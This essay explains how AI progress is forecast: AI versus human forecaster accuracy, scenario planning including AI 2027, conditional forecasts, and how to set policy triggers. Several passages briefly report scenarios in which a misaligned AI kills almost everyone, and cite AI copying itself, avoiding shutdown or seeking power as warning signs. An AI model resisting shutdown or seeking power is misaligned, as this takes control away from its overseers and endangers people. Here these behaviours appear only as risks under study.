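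A "statistically indistinguishable" result also doesn't show that two forecasters are equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's test for Cassi gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. A small test would often produce such a result even if there were a real difference.

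To show that AI and human forecasters perform equally well, researchers would have to decide how large a difference matters, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that difference in either direction. In spring 2026, the interval for Metaculus' bot team ran from 4.87 points behind the Pros to 2.37 ahead. If a difference of 2 points matters, the test, which used 99 questions, could not rule out a meaningful lead for either the humans or the AI. Even if the measured gap had been zero, researchers would have needed about 325 questions to narrow the interval to 2 points on either side.

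### What speed adds

FutureSearch's forecast about respiratory infections took five minutes and cost $8. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. At $8 each, $10,000 would pay for a daily forecast for more than three years.

Frequent forecasts are useful because news can change a probability a lot. Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of approval by December, and then an advisory committee votes for it. If drugs that are approved in time are three times as likely to win such a vote as drugs that aren't, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability to 43%. A panel that answers once a month could be using the old figure for weeks, but an AI system could update it the same day. When METR published a new task-horizon measurement midway through the 2026 expert survey, an AI panel could have answered every question again.

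Speed also lets a system read sources that people would skip. Telling the Future reports that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. It says a language model can do in half an hour what would take a human forecaster a week.

A fast update can be an overreaction. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders swung towards betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. In a Financial Times test on later interest-rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market, but it relied heavily on market prices and would probably have followed a similar swing. Good Judgment chose the 2023 example from its own record, so it doesn't show how often it is better to hold a forecast steady.

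### Where AI forecasters are weaker or untested

Tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen, but decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi already sells conditional forecasts and is confident in them, but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

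The institute's new benchmark for conditional forecasts was still months away in November, and no other general one seems to have appeared since. *No Note Is an Island* (2026), published that month, includes a much narrower test. Language models and 12 people answered the same 40 questions about how policy changes would affect activity on Weibo Annotations, a fact-checking system on a Chinese social network. They predicted whether activity would rise, fall or stay within 20% of what it would have been without the change. The 40 questions cover only five policy changes, so they provide much less evidence than 40 unrelated ones would. The baseline for each change is also a statistical estimate, because nobody could observe the same weeks without the change.

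This problem affects all causal forecasts, which estimate what difference an action makes. For example, a recession may follow one party's victory because the economy was already weak and voters blamed the other party. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study such forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, though success at forecasting in a game may not carry over to politics.

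Long-range AI forecasts are hard to test. The Metaculus Cup runs for four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to score their five-year predictions. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting several years ahead. Testing a current model on questions from 2010 wouldn't show whether he is right, because its training data include the answers.

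Unprecedented events are hard to forecast even in simulations. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested whether forecasting models could use a simulated system's history to predict its response to a further event. All the models did well when the event repeated values from the history, and much worse when it went beyond them. They did better when the history included more events, but a truly new development has few or no past events to draw on.

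In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Not long afterwards, OpenAI made its claim about the Navier-Stokes problem, which is one of them. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the forecaster then raises all its forecasts about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

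Combining several bots may not help either, because many of them use the same models. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of outside bots after its spring tournament, nine of the ten highest scorers who replied had used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. If that model underestimates AI progress, their bots will probably share the error, and averaging their forecasts won't remove it.

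## What can scenarios and conditional forecasts add?

Scenario planners work out the consequences of an assumption, such as fast progress, which AI forecasters still do poorly. They describe a few possible futures in enough detail to check whether the parts fit together, usually without assigning probabilities. This can expose problems that a list of separate forecasts would miss, but there is little evidence that it improves decisions. A vivid story also tends to seem likelier than it is. Conditional forecasts help with this by connecting a distant outcome to signs that people can observe within months or a few years.

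### From nuclear war to oil

After the Second World War, the US Air Force set up the RAND Corporation, whose analysts tried to plan nuclear war by calculation. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes an early RAND model that called for a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers to overwhelm Soviet air defences. The planes would carry no bombs, because the country lacked the material to arm them, and the analysts had given no weight to the pilots' lives.

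Nobody had lived through a war between two nuclear powers, so Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, wrote scenarios of such wars to give planners what he called "ersatz experience". The method later spread to business, where Pierre Wack led the best-known programme at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. *We Can't Prevent Future Nuclear Wars Unless We Imagine Them Today* (Common Dreams, 2021) describes the aim of Shell's approach as breaking the habit of assuming that the future will look much like the present.

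Suppose an electricity company has to decide how to expand a town's network by 2040. Its planners first set aside what is fairly settled, such as the age of the existing cables. They then pick the two uncertainties that matter most to the decision, in this case how many people will drive electric cars and how many homes will have solar panels. Combining a high and a low extreme for each gives four scenarios.

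| | Few solar homes | Many solar homes |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly electric cars** | Demand jumps every evening | Power is cheap at noon and scarce in the evening |
| **Mostly petrol cars** | Demand barely changes | The company sells less power but still has to maintain every line |

The planners write an account of each future and check that it makes sense. If power were cheap at noon, drivers would want to charge their cars then. An account in which they all still plug in at six in the evening therefore needs a reason, such as a shortage of chargers at workplaces. The planners also take each future as given and ask what must have happened first, a method called backcasting. This suggests early signs to watch for, such as the share of electric cars among new registrations. They also look for choices that work well in several futures. Buying land for a substation now might be useful in both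 futures with electric cars and cost little in the other two.

Planners today often ask outsiders to criticise their drafts. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, collected structured feedback on its AI scenarios from independent experts and informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Such exchanges can catch mistakes, but they also make agreement between different groups' scenarios less surprising.

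### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Shell's reputation for scenario planning owes a lot to the 1973 oil crisis, which its planners had considered in advance. This is a single case, and nobody can observe how Shell would have done without its scenarios. When a team writes several contrasting scenarios, one of them is also likely to resemble what happens, whether or not it helped anyone make a decision.

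Scoblic and Tetlock report that forecasters complain that scenario planning lacks consistent evidence of its benefits. A convincing test would randomly assign similar organisations to plan with or without scenarios and compare their decisions years later. This would be slow and expensive, and the organisers would have to agree on what counts as a good decision. Much of the support for scenarios therefore comes from participants who say the exercise changed how they think, which may be true even if their decisions did not improve.

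Scenarios can also be too varied to guide a decision. In 2020 RAND described four possible Chinas in 2050, which it called "triumphant", "ascendant", "stagnant" and "imploding". Scoblic and Tetlock point out that these cover rise, fall and everything in between. A government could look for policies that help in all four cases, but if it can't prepare for every one, it needs to know which is most likely.

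### How the AI 2027 team built its scenario

Unlike Shell's kind of scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was an attempt to predict what would happen. Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. According to the AI Futures Project, the team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander later rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

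Lifland explained on AXRP that the team used its forecasts in the story in different ways. The forecasts of computing power came early, and the team could easily copy them in and adjust them. To choose the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one it considered most likely. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and of how fast it would improve after that, came later and mostly explained the team's reasoning. They affected the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much work.

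A forecaster can update a probability in a minute, but a detailed scenario may need months of rewriting, which is a drawback when forecasts change quickly. AI 2027 kept its dates even though lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028 by publication.

About 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, also informed the scenario. In the AI Futures Project's version, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out events from April 2027. By then, a US company has built an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. The game starts there because the team considered this the last point in its story that was close to a robust prediction. Every run included cyberattacks, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few ended in a world war. The exercises show what players thought of doing, but not how likely a war is, because players risk nothing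 by starting one.

The finished story contains many claims that people can check:

- In early 2026, AI makes the leading company's progress on algorithms 50% faster.
- That company, which the story calls OpenBrain, earns $35 billion in 2026 and needs 6 gigawatts of power.
- The US stock market rises 30% in 2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.
- AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and is much better than the best people at every cognitive task by December.

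Even such precise claims leave some room for argument. OpenBrain is fictional, so anyone scoring its revenue has to choose a real company to compare it with. The team's review of the 2025 predictions, described earlier, used OpenAI. Claims such as "the mainstream narrative around AI has changed" are harder to score.

### How likely did its creators think it was?

On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo said the scenario was the future that seemed most likely to the team, but that the real one would probably differ in many ways. Both statements can be true because the most likely of many possibilities can still be improbable. The team's modal (single most likely) year was 2027. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 14% to 2029 and smaller shares to each later year, the modal year is also 2027, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the cumulative probability reaches 50% only at the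 end of 2029.

Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The team was less certain about the later parts. Its forecasts up to the end of 2026 mainly extended existing trends. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything during the following year, but the team thought this change could take up to five times as long or happen up to five times as fast.

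Some details were less likely than the dates. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, so the complete story could be at most 20% likely, even if everything else in it were certain. In the darker of the two endings, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) kills almost everyone. But Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and he says many of the authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the story.

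### Why detail makes a story less likely

Each extra event in a story can only lower the probability that all of it happens. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If a scenario has five steps and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is about one in three. A reader may still feel about 80% confident in the ending, because each step seems safe. With ten such steps, the chance that they all happen falls to 11%.

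Scenarios can mislead people because detail often makes a story more convincing. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of people who consider a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with China from any cause. The first cannot be more likely, because the second includes it. *The rise of the futurists* makes a related criticism of policymakers who use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. One common tactic it describes is to ask only whether an outcome is possible instead of how probable it is.

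Working through a scenario can also distort experts' judgement. In experiments that Philip Tetlock described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts explored scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, they gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts, who had made better forecasts in his other research, were more prone to this error. Scoblic and Tetlock add that people who have imagined a future are quicker to see evidence that it is arriving.

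The five-step calculation gives the probability of the whole story, but there may be other ways to reach the same ending. If the story has a 33% chance, and the ending has a 40% chance when the story fails, the ending's total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.4, or about 60%. Showing that *AI 2027* is unlikely to be right in every detail therefore doesn't show that its ending is unlikely.

Removing every unlikely event doesn't make a scenario realistic either. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month will leave the event out, even though the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more such surprises, though this would have given critics more improbable details to attack.

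### What writers learn from the details

The main defence of detailed scenarios is that writing them reveals gaps in a plan. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The writers realised that each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they say this also changed which policies they consider urgent.

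The *AI 2027* team had less success with the scenario's hopeful ending, in which the leading company slows down for a few months and solves its safety problem. Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if the problem took much longer to solve, but couldn't make the international politics seem realistic. This is weak evidence that no such path exists, since a few writers may have failed to think of it. The attempt did show the team that its good ending assumed the safety problem could be solved within months.

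More detail might have helped forecasters during COVID-19. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forecaster admits overestimating the difference between countries with and without lockdowns. As hospitals filled, many people stayed home without an order. Anyone trying to describe full restaurants in a city with overflowing hospitals would probably have noticed that the scene made no sense, which is easier to miss when working only with growth rates. The forecaster acknowledges that this may be hindsight.

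These examples support using scenarios to find questions and weak points in a plan, but Tetlock's objection still stands. The best protection is to write several detailed scenarios so that no single story dominates. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*, but Lifland was disappointed with the results. The title also encouraged readers to focus on the year 2027, which Lifland said they did more than the team had anticipated.

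### How an early sign changes a probability

A scenario is more useful when people know which early events should make them believe it more or less. Conditional forecasts show this by giving the probability of an outcome if an early event happens and if it doesn't.

Suppose a new disease is spreading abroad, and past experience suggests a 20% chance that it will cause an epidemic at home. Health officials watch for local infections in people who haven't travelled. They think this sign would appear within two weeks in 80% of the cases that lead to an epidemic and in 10% of those that don't. In 1,000 such situations:

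- 200 lead to an epidemic, and the sign appears in 160 of them.
- 800 don't, and the sign appears in 80 of them.

The sign therefore appears 240 times, and an epidemic follows in 160, so seeing it raises the probability from 20% to 67%. It fails to appear 760 times, and an epidemic still follows in 40, so not seeing it lowers the probability to 5%. This is Bayes' rule:

P(epidemic | sign) = P(sign | epidemic) × P(epidemic) / P(sign)

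The two answers, weighted by how likely the sign is to appear or not, also have to average to the starting forecast of 20%. The sign has a 24% chance of appearing, and 0.24 × 67% + 0.76 × 5% is about 20%. Someone who says that both the sign and its absence would make an epidemic more likely has made a mistake.

Officials can choose between signs by comparing how much each would change the forecast on average. For each sign, they multiply the size of the change if it appears by the chance that it appears, do the same for its absence, and add the two results. The table compares three signs.

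| Sign within two weeks | Frequency with / without an epidemic | Probability if seen | Probability if not seen | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local infections without travel | 80% / 10% | 67% | 5% | 22 points |
| Hospitals run out of beds | 10% / 0.5% | 83% | 18% | 3 points |
| National news covers the disease | 95% / 90% | 21% | 11% | 1.6 points |

Full hospitals would be the most alarming sign, but they rank far below local infections because they would rarely appear so early, even before an epidemic. News coverage is almost certain either way. If P is the starting probability, the average change equals

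2 × P × (1 − P) × the difference between the two frequencies

P is the same for every sign, so officials can rank the signs by that difference alone. Estimating the frequencies is harder. If local infections would appear in 30% of the harmless cases instead of 10%, seeing them would raise the probability to only 40%.

Conditional forecasts can also show which step of a longer story people disagree about. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that readers keep the structure of another person's model and fill in their own probabilities. In the five-step story, a reader who agrees with four of the 80% estimates but gives the third step 30% gets an overall probability of 12%. The reader and the original forecaster then know to argue about the third step.

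### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such signs for one of the largest disagreements about AI, which is whether it will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about the risk discussed it for eight weeks. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds.

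Discussion barely moved the sceptics, whose median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited a change outside the discussions, which was that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between their forecasts.

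One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. But participants' own estimates implied that the answer would narrow a typical gap between the two sides by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

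The groups' long-term forecasts help explain why it would change so little. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Few events before 2030 could distinguish between those dates. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

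A question can matter even if its answer moves a forecast by less than a percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues give two hypothetical examples, each with a sign that has a 20% chance of appearing.

| | Starting forecast | If the sign appears | If it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 7.5 points |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.95 points |

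The sceptic's average change is only about an eighth as large, but the sign would more than triple the sceptic's estimated probability of a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured how informative a question is as a percentage of how informative it would be to know the final outcome. Both examples score about 5% to 10%, and at least half of each group had a question that scored this well.

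These figures depend on people correctly predicting how they will react, but in 2030 those people may find reasons to keep their old views. The study also did not establish how the questions are related. A single advance in AI could cause several signs to appear together, so their effects can't simply be added up.

The institute also developed a way to find more informative questions. In McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed experts about which events would change their view of AI risk, and superforecasters then estimated how much each event would change theirs. Questions from this process that would resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Only eight superforecasters made the estimates, and they were again predicting their own reactions. Still, the result suggests that popular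 questions are often not the most informative about the distant future.

Metaculus later published four of the indicators, each with a pair of conditional questions about whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Only one question in each pair can be scored, because the indicator either happens or doesn't. That question may not be scored until 2100, so for now the pairs mainly show what forecasters believe.

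### Attaching short-range forecasts to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners describe several distant futures, and forecasters then answer a cluster of short-range questions whose results would favour some of those futures over others. The questions are short-range because, according to Scoblic and Tetlock, even the best forecasters do little better than guessing on political events three to five years away. A government that wants to know what China will be like in 2050, for example, can ask forecasters about next year and use the answers to update its view of 2050.

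Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) explains the idea with COVID-19. In one scenario life soon returns to normal, and in another the pandemic drags on and disrupts world trade. Forecasters in autumn 2020 could estimate how likely it was that an effective vaccine would be available by the following spring. If they thought it unlikely, a company would have reason to prepare for a long pandemic.

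Intelligence agencies have used lists of warning signs since at least the early 1960s, when US analysts listed actions, such as large troop movements, that might precede an attack by the Soviet bloc. Scoblic and Tetlock mainly add a probability for each sign, and a rise in that probability can provide a warning before the sign appears. In the disease example, forecasters first give local infections a 24% chance of appearing. If they raise that to 50%, the probability of an epidemic should rise from 20% to 36%, because 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 5% = 36%. This assumes that the news behind the change affects the probability of an epidemic only by making local infections more likely.

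For the "triumphant" China scenario, they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Taiwan kept the island, and growth in 2023 was around 5%. But these results are weak evidence about 2050, because both events were unlikely even if China would later dominate the world. Suppose the scenario had a 20% chance of coming true. Suppose also that growth above 10% had a 10% chance if China was on that path and a 1% chance otherwise. The lower growth then reduces the scenario's probability only to about 18.5%. The growth question would have been useful mainly if the answer had been yes.

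Choosing good signs is difficult because people often misjudge which current events will prove historically important. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million US State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at this. Precise questions prevent analysts from reinterpreting a sign after the fact, but they don't show which sign to choose. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint proposal from RAND and Metaculus, starts with the forces that are both most important to a policy and most uncertain. This favours questions that could change a decision over ones with a nearly certain answer.

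Scoblic and Tetlock also recommend varied questions, so that no single sign has too much influence. Suppose a scenario has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and three signs are each twice as likely if it is coming true as if it is not. If all three appear and are independent, the odds double three times to 8 to 4, or 67%. But if all three are reports of the same AI breakthrough, they count as one sign and the probability rises only to 33%, about half what an analyst would get by counting them separately.

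## When should one act if forecasts go out of date quickly?

People need to act early enough to finish in time, even if the forecast is uncertain. If a danger doubles every few months and the response takes a year and a half, they may need to start while the danger is still a small fraction of its later size. Forecasts are least reliable that far ahead, but planners can still choose options that would work at several speeds of change and agree in advance which observations will trigger the next step.

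### Choosing without a trusted probability

Suppose a government is considering an inspection programme for a new technology. It can wait, build the programme in stages, or build all of it now. The table gives invented total costs in millions, counting both spending and damage.

| Option | Slow change | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Build in stages | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Build everything now | 50 | 50 | 50 |

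The usual method weights each cost by its probability. If slow change has a 70% chance, medium 20% and fast 10%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 18. Building in stages has an expected cost of 21.5 and building everything costs 50, so the government should wait. If the next forecast changes the probabilities to 60%, 25% and 15%, the expected cost is 25 for waiting and 24.25 for building in stages, so the government should build in stages. Few forecasts of a fast-moving technology are accurate enough to show which of those two sets of probabilities is right.

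Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. *Lecture 04* of a 2025 course (*Lecture 04*, 2025) adapts the formula from work by Robert Lempert and Myles Collins. For costs, it is

regret = cost of the chosen option − lowest cost at that speed

| Option | Slow change | Medium | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
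| Build in stages | 15 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Build everything now | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Building in stages has the smallest worst-case regret, at 15, and the government can work this out without estimating any probabilities. But it would get the same answer even if it were 99% sure of slow change. The result also depends on which futures are included. If someone adds a very fast future in which the three options cost 400, 300 and 60, the worst-case regret of building in stages rises to 240, and building everything now becomes the least-regret choice, however unlikely that future is.

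A third approach is to work out how wrong the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. If we leave out the medium speed, building in stages has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of fast change is between about 27% and 78%. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it lies in that range.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at RAND, applies this kind of test to hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), Lempert, Popper and colleagues present it as an alternative to planning around a single best estimate.

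A model that can't predict a battle may still help a commander find out which mix of ships would do badly under many different assumptions. Supporters of robust decision making therefore think that sceptics at RAND asked the wrong question in 1982. Britain had sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, and the voyage gave RAND's analysts about two months to simulate the coming war. The sceptics challenged the analysts who built combat simulations to predict its course. The analysts declined, saying that their models provided insight and not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth.

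For the inspection programme, analysts would simulate each option under many combinations of growth rate, building time and damage. They might find that building in stages fails mostly when the technology doubles in under four months and the last stage takes over a year. The government can then judge whether that combination is plausible, speed up the last stage, and watch the doubling time. The aim is to find an option that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another would have done better in the one that happens.

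Planners can also examine a written plan for assumptions that would ruin it if they proved false. If a plan assumes that 200 inspectors can be hired in six months, the government can make that more likely by paying for training now, or arrange to borrow staff in case hiring fails. A low number of applicants would be an early sign of trouble.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI. Plans that depend on an agreed forecast can stall because people don't agree, or fail because the forecast was wrong. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell each other what they would do if it began. Running many simulations provides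 little protection if they all leave out the same important possibility.

### Where must a trigger be set?

A plan with later stages needs a trigger, an observable level or event that starts the next one. If the trigger is at level T and the danger begins at level X, a quantity that doubles every D days takes D · log₂(X/T) days to get from one to the other. That time must be at least as long as the lead time L, which includes noticing the signal and deciding what to do. The highest safe trigger is therefore

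T = X · 2^(−L/D)

The table uses a lead time of 18 months, or 548 days, and METR's three estimates of how fast the AI task horizon doubles. For illustration, it sets the danger level at 167 hours, or one working month.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Trigger as a share of the danger level | Trigger in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.8 | 1/7 | 24 hours |
| 131 days | 4.2 | 1/18 | 9 hours |
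| 89 days | 6.2 | 1/71 | 2.3 hours |

By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed the lowest of these triggers by the end of 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed the middle one in February 2026. The highest is above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable, so a government that chose this trigger might not be able to tell when a model had reached it.

If the doubling time is shorter than planners assumed, the warning time shrinks in proportion. A trigger set to give 18 months' warning (548 days) at a doubling time of 196 days gives only 548 × 89/196 = 249 days, or about eight months, if the true doubling time is 89 days. Even within the confidence interval for the middle estimate, 107 to 161 days, the trigger needed for 18 months' warning ranges from 1/35 to 1/11 of the danger level. Planners who can't narrow that range have to choose between a trigger that may be too late and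 one that will probably be early.

### Living with false alarms

An earlier trigger is more likely to be a false alarm because growth has more time to stop before it becomes dangerous. Suppose growth has a 10% chance of stopping permanently before each doubling. The chance that it continues through n more doublings is then 0.9ⁿ. A trigger set 2.8 doublings below the danger level would be a false alarm 26% of the time, and one set 6.2 doublings below it would be a false alarm 48% of the time.

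Splitting the response into stages makes false alarms cheaper. Suppose the full response costs 50 million. The government spends 5 million in the first year on planning, training and contracts it can cancel, and the other 45 million in the last six months. The second stage has a lead time of only six months, so it can have a much higher trigger.

| Doubling time | First trigger | False alarms | Second trigger | False alarms |
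|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1/7 | 26% | 1/1.9 | 9% |
| 131 days | 1/18 | 36% | 1/2.6 | 14% |
| 89 days | 1/71 | 48% | 1/4.2 | 19% |

At the fastest rate, growth has about a 65% chance of continuing from the first trigger to the second. Expected spending is therefore 5 + 0.65 × 45, or about 34 million, compared with 50 million if the government commits to everything at the first trigger.

This saving depends on the government being able to end the measure. Staff and contractors may campaign to keep a temporary programme, and companies may already have moved abroad because of a temporary ban. An expiry date helps, because officials then have to make a case for continuing the measure.

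A shorter lead time is better still. Halving it from 18 months to nine raises the trigger for the fastest growth from 1/71 of the danger level to about 1/8, and cuts false alarms from 48% to 28%. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to shorten lead times. Governments could remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI, and decision-makers could learn about the likely problems now so that they need less time in a crisis. Some steps may be possible only in advance. Their example is an agreement to share power after human-level AI arrives, which they think people must work on before rapid change begins.

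### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks appears slowly, and major laws usually take years. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Rules based on training compute illustrate the first danger. Some governments require extra precautions for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers. A model below the threshold may therefore have abilities that lawmakers expected only above it.

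Sarma and colleagues, in RAND's 2026 review of AI forecasting, describe the risks of both waiting and acting early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the failure will be obvious. If it arrives in 2050, early testing centres and technical staff will still have been useful. But badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. The possibility of catastrophe can also seem to justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

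Waiting is worthwhile only if better evidence is likely to arrive before the last safe date to start acting. Collecting evidence deliberately can make that more likely. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends such "evidence-seeking" policy and warns that an AI system's behaviour can change abruptly, with effects that spread quickly to connected systems. Requiring companies to report accidents, for example, costs much less than restricting their products, and the reports could show whether restrictions are necessary. Several jurisdictions have introduced reporting requirements, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* they are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

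### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should plan for a broad range of dates for transformative AI, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of those experts give wide ranges themselves. He defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. In 2026, his median estimate was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

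Planners need to know how likely each possible date is, which a single date doesn't show. Ord reads a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, as giving transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan that assumed the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong about the timing. Ord also thinks it is irresponsible to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acting as if it won't.

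Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take longer. A book needs about five years to have much influence, and he puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive before then at one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. Starting a new research field or organisation can also be worthwhile, since it may have many years to grow.

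The result depends heavily on the forecast. On Kokotajlo's figures, a project that pays off in January 2033 has a 63% chance of being too late, so it would have to be about 2.7 times as valuable as one that pays off immediately. One reader of Ord's essay argued that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because early arrival would be more dangerous, a world that resembles today's is easier to plan for, and work done for early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives later. Ord partly agrees, since he thinks AI safety work may be worth more now, while few people are doing it. But he warns that the leading companies, governments and public mood could be different by 2035, so plans made for today's conditions may not work.

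His advice applies best to a whole community or government, which can divide its effort between early and late dates. One person usually has to choose a project, and the best choice depends on their skills and on what others are already doing.

### How closely should planners watch?

Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring often, using several indicators and setting explicit triggers for reassessment. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and people directed, checked and revised it. Readers should therefore check the cited source before relying on a fact from the review, but they can judge its recommendations by the reasoning given.

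The trigger formula supports the case for frequent monitoring. If officials check an indicator once a year, up to 12 months can pass before they notice that it has reached the trigger, which extends an 18-month lead time to 30 months. With a doubling time of 89 days, this lowers the trigger from 1/71 of the danger level to about 1/1,200. Monthly checks lower it only to 1/90.

Using several indicators can reduce both missed warnings and false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time. If the indicators are independent and officials act when at least two agree, the officials will respond to about 90% of real dangers and have false alarms about 10% of the time. The benefit disappears if all three indicators depend on the same faulty test.

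The review gives two examples of triggers, either of which should make planners reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. One is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating over half of AI research. The first would come late for a response with an 18-month lead time, because on the 131-day doubling trend, AI would go from two-week projects to month-long ones in about four months.

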